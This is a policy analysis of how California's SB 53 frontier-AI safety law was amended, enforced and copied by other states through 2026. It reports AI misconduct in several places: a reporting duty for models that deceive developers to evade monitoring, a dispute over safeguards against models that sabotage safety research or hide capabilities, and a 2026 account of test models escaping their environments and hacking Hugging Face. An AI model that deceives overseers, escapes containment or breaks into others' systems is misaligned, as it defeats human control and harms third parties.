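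The new process for changing who is covered addresses several of the associations' complaints about the Attorney General. The Department of Technology must make recommendations every year, starting by 2027, and only the legislature can act on them. The department may also recommend criteria based on what models can do, which gives the associations a new opportunity to argue for regulation based on risk.

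BSA had reason to be pleased with the new list of critical safety incidents, because Wiener narrowed or removed four of the five kinds in the July text. Companies no longer have to report that a model has reached one of their own danger thresholds for the first time. Loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. BSA's example of an employee who briefly gets access to model weights through a clerical error is no longer reportable. Wiener left only "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" unchanged, though BSA had also called it unclear.

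### Requests that Wiener partly met

The associations wanted the law to cover only intentionally false statements. They got an exception for false statements that are made in good faith and are reasonable under the circumstances. If an executive carelessly misread test results and sincerely told the public that a model cannot help with biological weapons, the associations' preferred wording would have protected the company because the statement was not intentionally false. The final law may not, because misreading the results may not have been reasonable.

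The exclusion for public information is also narrower than the marginal-risk standard that the associations wanted, because it applies only to what a model tells people. The law now excludes the risk from a model repeating instructions that anyone can find in substantially the same form on a website. It still covers the risk of a model breaking into computer systems without meaningful human oversight, even if criminals could do the same with ordinary hacking tools.

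### The revenue threshold

The associations mainly asked the state to regulate models by risk instead of by the size of their developer. The bill moved away from this request twice, first when an amendment added a revenue threshold and again when another raised it.

According to the privacy committee's July analysis, Anthropic had recently mentioned the $100 million figure when it proposed its own transparency rules. No comparable public source exists for the $500 million figure. The associations could not have discussed either figure in their July letter because the bill had no revenue threshold yet. In August, BSA described the $100 million threshold but did not ask for a higher one.

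The effect is easiest to see for three imaginary companies that have each trained a model above the computing threshold.

| Annual revenue | 8 July | 17 July | 2 September | 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | Full duties | None | None | Light duties |
| $300 million | Full duties | Full duties | None | Light duties |
| $600 million | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties |

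Companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million gained most from the higher threshold. Venture-capital groups invest in such companies, which fits the secondhand report that these groups had a part in the change. Google and Meta gained nothing from it directly, and it spared some of their potential rivals. An association that includes both kinds of company might well have avoided asking for a higher threshold in writing.

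On 5 September Wiener added light duties for the smaller companies, which brought them partly back into the bill. The associations overlooked this when they complained in September that the bill covered frontier models "only if" the developer had at least $500 million in revenue. The bill also began to count the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so a large company cannot avoid the full duties by training its models in a small subsidiary.

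### How contractors lost their protection

In July, the associations objected to counting contractors as employees but suggested continuing to protect them under a new term, "covered person". Wiener could have changed the term and kept the policy, but the 5 September text left contractors out. The July text had also barred developers from using contracts to silence outside firms that worked on catastrophic risk, or those firms' staff. The September text removed that protection too.

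The associations also worried that too many people could use the protections, so their solution may have been only a polite way to object. Even so, proposing it makes their letter a poor explanation for the final wording. The pressure from AI companies that Encode's Sunny Gandhi described is a better explanation, because outside testers can learn a lot about an unreleased model. The governor's experts probably weren't the cause, because they had suggested that policymakers might protect reports about a broader range of activities.

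Several other changes reduced the protection. Under the July text, any employee could report that the company's activities posed a catastrophic risk. Now the employee must work on safety risks and have reasonable cause to believe that there is a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. In July the associations had asked for limits on abuse of the rules, and these changes gave them some of what they wanted. In September they asked to rely on existing law, but the signed text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), still adds a separate chapter to the Labor Code for whistleblowers at AI developers.

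### How a lower maximum raised most penalties

Committee staff correctly reported that the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. This concession was smaller than it sounds, because the $10 million maximum had applied only to a company that knowingly created a serious danger more than once. For most other violations, the maximum rose. In the table, "dangerous" means that the violation created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe.

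| Violation | Maximum on 17 July | Maximum in the final law |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing and not dangerous | $10,000, or nothing if the company fixed a first violation within 30 days | $1 million |
| Knowing but not dangerous | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Unknowing but dangerous | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing and dangerous, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing and dangerous, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

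Under the July text, a company that accidentally published a report late would have paid nothing if it published the report within 30 days of a warning. The final law has no such grace period, and the maximum penalty for the same mistake is 100 times the old limit. The penalty still depends on the severity of the violation, but companies now have to trust the Attorney General and the courts to be reasonable instead of relying on the limits in the July text.

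The final penalties apply only to large developers. According to committee staff, a smaller frontier developer must report critical safety incidents but does not face this penalty for failing to. The new maximum of $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. It is trivial for Google, and the old maximum of $10 million would not have been much of a deterrent to Google either.

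This change is strong evidence that the associations did not write the September amendments. The 17 July text contained part of what they wanted, a grace period and a low limit for paperwork errors, and the September text removed both. Anyone drafting the bill for CalChamber would have kept those protections and cut the larger penalties. Somebody who wanted a shorter, simpler clause with one number could easily have removed the protections without noticing how much they mattered to the associations.

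### What the sponsors kept and gained

The sponsors lost many details but kept the main duties, and one of those duties is now worded more firmly. The July text required large developers only to write, implement and publish their safety plans. The final text states that they must "comply with" the plans.

The law also kept a requirement that companies report one type of incident even if no one has been hurt, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. If AI systems start to escape human control, such a report may be the state's earliest warning.

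The bill became stricter in a few respects after the sponsors wrote their July letter. The 8 July text defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the committee lowered the threshold to more than 50. The committee also added a duty to warn the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Both changes survived, as did the yearly summary of incidents for the governor and legislature, though the Office of Emergency Services will write it instead of the Attorney General. The September amendments also required large developers to review their safety plans at least once a year.

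The sponsors' July letter asked for none of these gains, so the sponsors cannot simply take credit for them. Committee staff explained most of them by citing the experts' report or the RAISE Act. The new duties for smaller frontier developers even contradict the sponsors' promise that the bill would not burden smaller companies. The sponsors may have wanted some of these changes all along, but the same caution applies to them as to CalChamber.

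### Who else wanted the changes?

The governor's influence is the strongest alternative explanation for the 5 September amendments. Encode told CalMatters that the governor's office had helped shape them, and two changes to the text also suggest its involvement. The July version of the bill had the Attorney General receive incident reports and decide which developers the law would cover. The September version sent the reports to the Office of Emergency Services and had the Department of Technology advise on coverage. Both agencies belong to the governor's administration, while California's voters elect the Attorney General separately. The associations had not suggested the Department of Technology for that role, and none of the public letters asked Wiener to send incident reports to a different office.

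That move also has a more ordinary explanation. In July the privacy committee's staff had asked whether the Attorney General was the right authority to respond quickly to an imminent threat, and an emergency office is an obvious alternative. But if Newsom's staff were negotiating the text, they very likely had a say in which of the governor's agencies would do the work. The Attorney General still enforces the law and receives reports from whistleblowers.

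Newsom may also have wanted the light duties for smaller developers, since his SB 1047 veto message complained that the bill left out smaller models. The associations quoted that complaint in July, so the text alone does not show whether Wiener was answering them or Newsom. The amendment does not fully satisfy either, because the law still does not cover small models below the computing threshold.

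AI companies are the more likely source of the changes that protect companies' internal information, such as the confidentiality of risk assessments for models in internal use. Only companies with powerful unreleased models had much to gain from this confidentiality, and the trade associations had not raised it separately in July. The clause that lets the Office of Emergency Services recognize equally strict federal rules gives OpenAI a small part of what Chris Lehane asked Newsom for in August. The law does not include his request about the European code.

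The experts' report can explain only some of the amendments, and somebody else must have wanted the ones that went against its advice. The exclusion for public information fits the experts' advice to consider the risk that AI adds. They also wanted the law's thresholds to be adaptable, and the Department of Technology can recommend replacing them. Other amendments moved the bill away from their advice. The experts had favored outside evaluation and warned against thresholds based on a developer's size. They had also written that other industries learn from reports of near misses, but SB 53 no longer requires most such reports.

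In their September letter, the associations thanked Wiener for changes they had requested in July, but attacked the quarterly internal-use reports and the $1 million penalty, which were new on 5 September. This suggests that Wiener accepted some of their July requests and settled the reports and penalties with somebody else, although trade associations do sometimes attack in public what they have accepted in private.

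## What did the groups do after the bill passed, and how have their predictions fared?

The legislature passed SB 53 on 13 September 2025, and Newsom signed it on 29 September. Between those dates, the trade associations spent most of their public effort on other bills.

### Who asked for a veto?

Tech Policy Press reported that CCIA and Chamber of Progress had called on Newsom to veto SB 53, but neither group seems to have published a letter requesting a veto. CCIA's *California Wraps Up Legislative Session With AI, Chatbot Measures Under Consideration* (2025), dated 15 September, complained that the bill "inappropriately focuses on large developers" and ignored other companies that modify a model and make it more dangerous, but it did not ask for a veto. On 13 October CCIA (2025) was still "concerned" about the combined effect of SB 53 and another new law, but it requested vetoes of two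 other bills that day. The two groups may have made their case against SB 53 privately.

The only published veto request that names SB 53 seems to be a letter CTA (2025) sent on 12 August, a month before the bill passed. CTA asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him in its "current form". About three weeks after the letter, the Assembly removed the independent audits, CTA's main specific complaint, so the bill never reached him in that form.

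The associations were willing to ask for vetoes of other bills. TechNet (2025) and its allies wrote to Newsom on 15 September opposing AB 56, on social media warning labels. CalChamber (2025) led a letter on 18 September against SB 7, the workplace bill, and CCIA (2025) led one the next day against AB 1064, on children's use of AI. On 29 September NetChoice, another tech trade association, asked for five vetoes in a letter by Lilly (2025), *One Big Beautiful Veto Request*. SB 53, which Newsom signed the same day, was not one of the five.

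The year before, CalChamber (2024) led a coalition that urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, which it said had "missed the mark entirely". In October 2025 CalChamber (2025) published the final status of its top-priority bills, which included 18 under privacy and cybersecurity, many of them about AI, but not SB 53. CalChamber had never dropped its "oppose unless amended" position on SB 53, but it apparently did not think the bill mattered much to its members. It would also have been awkward to ask Newsom to veto a text that his office had helped negotiate.

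### What they said about the signing

Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) put access to computing power ahead of safety, as the sponsor's director had done at the hearings. Encode's Sunny Gandhi called the law a win for California and for "the AI industry as a whole", according to Tech Policy Press. Gandhi's colleague Nathan Calvin later told The New Republic that no American jurisdiction had ever said so clearly that catastrophic risk from AI was worth taking seriously.

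The critics were fairly restrained after Newsom signed the bill. The American Innovators Network, which represents "Little Tech", said in *“Little Tech” Responds to Governor Newsom Signing SB 53 Into Law* (2025) that it shared the bill's intent but feared "a patchwork of 50-state compliance regimes". Andreessen Horowitz made much the same point. Although Meta belongs to both associations that had reportedly asked for a veto, it called the law "a positive step".

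### The first accusation

Supporters had promised that SB 53 would hold companies to their own commitments. The law took effect in January 2026, and its first public test came within weeks. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported that the Midas Project, one of the nonprofits OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, had accused the company of violating the law.

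The dispute was about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project said that at that level the framework requires extra safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do, and that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

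OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model. It also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment.

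The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that a company should fix its rules before a release if it finds them unclear. Calvin read the documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

OpenAI may be reading its safety plan correctly, but a plan does not bind a company very tightly if the company can decide what it means on the day it releases a model. OpenAI did state its interpretation openly, however, which let outsiders challenge it. Before 2026 they could have accused the company only of breaking a voluntary promise, but under SB 53 the same accusation could lead to a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

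Two of the 2025 amendments are relevant to the case. The associations won an exception for false statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, which might help OpenAI if the state accused it of misleading the public, but it does not seem to cover the separate duty to comply with the framework. The other amendment removed the independent audits. An auditor might have flagged the autonomy clause as too unclear to check, though the audits would not have begun until 2030.

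The argument also lends some support to the Business Software Alliance's (BSA) warning that developers would lack measurable thresholds, because OpenAI could not measure this threshold directly. But OpenAI wrote the threshold itself, so the legislature is hardly to blame for it.

The Attorney General's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. It does not seem to have announced any action against OpenAI since, and no court seems to have ruled on what "comply with" means. The supporters' claim has therefore only partly been tested. The law lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with its published plan, but nobody yet knows what happens to a company that doesn't follow its plan.

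### The hack that nobody had to report

The law's incident rules have worked less well. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, none of these incidents triggered SB 53, and OpenAI disclosed its incident voluntarily.

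Wiener had narrowed the list of reportable incidents in September 2025, after complaints from BSA, so a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. The separate clause on models that deceive their developers evidently did not apply. The July 2025 text might have covered the hack, and so might the bill New York's legislature had passed by then, which made an incident reportable if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A spokesman for the New York bill's author had told San Francisco Public Press that this could include events that had not yet hurt anyone.

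*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that Wiener called the omission a mistake. On 4 August, without waiting for a reporting rule, attorneys general from Iowa and other states outside California told OpenAI in a joint letter that it had failed to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026).

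The episode counts against several of the 2025 predictions. BSA had expected companies to swamp the state with reports of trivial incidents, but in this case a serious incident did not count as reportable. Chamber of Progress had worried that companies would prepare for speculative dangers instead of demonstrable harms. One of those speculative dangers, a model escaping its developer and breaking into another company, happened in less than a year, though far below the scale that the law calls catastrophic.

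The supporters' predictions have fared little better. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project had defended SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI's harms, but the most important evidence in the law's first year came from a company's voluntary announcement. OpenAI's summaries of internal risks may have given the state some warning, but they are confidential.

In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or evaluation. According to The Next Web, it wanted companies to monitor for behavior that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential data, which is almost exactly what happened in the Hugging Face hack. The change would not restore reporting of stolen model weights, or of escapes in which a model doesn't break into another system. Calvin found OpenAI's statement that it had supported SB 53 "a little funny", but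 he welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers.

The legislature was in the last days of its session, so it was unclear whether there was time to change the law. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. According to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the order revived parts of SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The following month, legislators questioned AI executives at a hearing, as Leathley (2026) reported in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*.

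The state's first summary of the incidents that companies have reported is due on 1 January 2027. It will give the first official count, but it will omit the best-known AI incident of 2026 unless OpenAI reported it voluntarily.

### Paperwork, secrets and departures

The prediction of heavy paperwork is the hardest to check, because SB 53 does not require companies to report what they spend on compliance. In April 2026, two Andreessen Horowitz executives writing about state AI laws were still proposing that companies report such costs anonymously, which suggests that they had no good figures themselves. The burden falls on a small number of large companies. San Francisco Public Press counted five in the Bay Area that met both of the law's thresholds when Newsom signed it: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. They were worth nearly $5.7 trillion combined, so even if the paperwork is tedious,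 it has probably not slowed them much.

Opponents also warned that safety plans would expose trade secrets and help attackers. The one public dispute over a plan's contents, about GPT-5.3-Codex, arose because a passage gave too little detail. This is weak evidence against the warning, since a company that had lost a secret through its own safety plan would have good reasons to keep quiet about it. But companies can redact their plans, and California's law, unlike New York's 2025 bill, gives officials no authority to see what was redacted. This protects companies well, and it also means that nobody outside them can check whether a redaction was justified.

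No large developer seems to have left California because of SB 53. CTA had predicted that audits "would drive innovation out of California", but the legislature removed the audits, so that prediction was never properly tested. The broader warning from CTA and its allies looks inaccurate so far. In 2025 OpenAI sought an easier way to comply, but a year later it was asking the state for a stricter law. That does not prove the rules are harmless, because OpenAI had just had a very public accident and wanted to look responsible.

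### Did other states pass conflicting laws?

The groups that warned of a patchwork of state laws were right that other states would follow California. New York and Illinois have both enacted frontier AI laws, and federal efforts to override state AI laws have not removed them. But so far the laws have differed less than the opponents predicted. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three states' laws as being about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

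In New York, trade associations including Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, BSA and CCIA had already written to legislative leaders in May 2025 to oppose the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Target NY AI Measure to Curb Public Safety Risks* (2025). They objected to "a prophylactic, pre-deployment regulatory regime", meaning rules that apply before a model has done any harm. The legislature passed the bill the next month, and venture capitalists then lobbied for a veto.

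They did not get one, but New York's final law is much closer to California's. It covers developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and limits the penalty for a first violation to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Both figures match SB 53, and neither was in the bill that the legislature had passed. Andreessen Horowitz had feared that other states would copy California in ways that hurt startups, but New York copied the revenue threshold, which protects them.

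Some differences remain, such as New York's shorter deadline for incident reports. That deadline is a nuisance for a company's lawyers, but a company that meets it also meets California's. State laws would conflict if one state prohibited something that another required, and nobody has pointed to an example.

OpenAI backed both the New York and the Illinois laws, although The Next Web describes them as stronger than SB 53. OpenAI calls this strategy "reverse federalism," in which states adopt compatible rules that eventually become the national standard. "Seems kinda like normal federalism to me," Calvin wrote. OpenAI's support does not show that the associations it belongs to agreed. BSA had preferred a single national law from the start, and a member can easily be more supportive in public than its lobbyists are.

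### The return of the audit

Independent audits have come up again in both California and Illinois. In 2025 CalChamber opposed AB 1405, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill on AI auditors, as premature. It also opposed SB 813, Senator Jerry McNerney's bill on certifying the safety of AI models, unless it was amended. Both bills stalled that year. AB 1405 died in the Senate Appropriations Committee on 29 August, the same day the Assembly Appropriations Committee announced the removal of SB 53's audit requirement.

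Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 in September 2026, after the hacks, and OpenAI supported both, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. By then, SB 813 had changed and would create a state commission to write standards for assessing AI systems, according to a 2026 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets rules on their independence, CIO Dive reported. Neither law seems to require the developers covered by SB 53 to hire an auditor. But California is now addressing the lack of auditing standards, which had been BSA's best argument against the audits in SB 53.

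Illinois went further than California with SB 315, signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028, two years before those that business groups helped to remove from SB 53 would have started.
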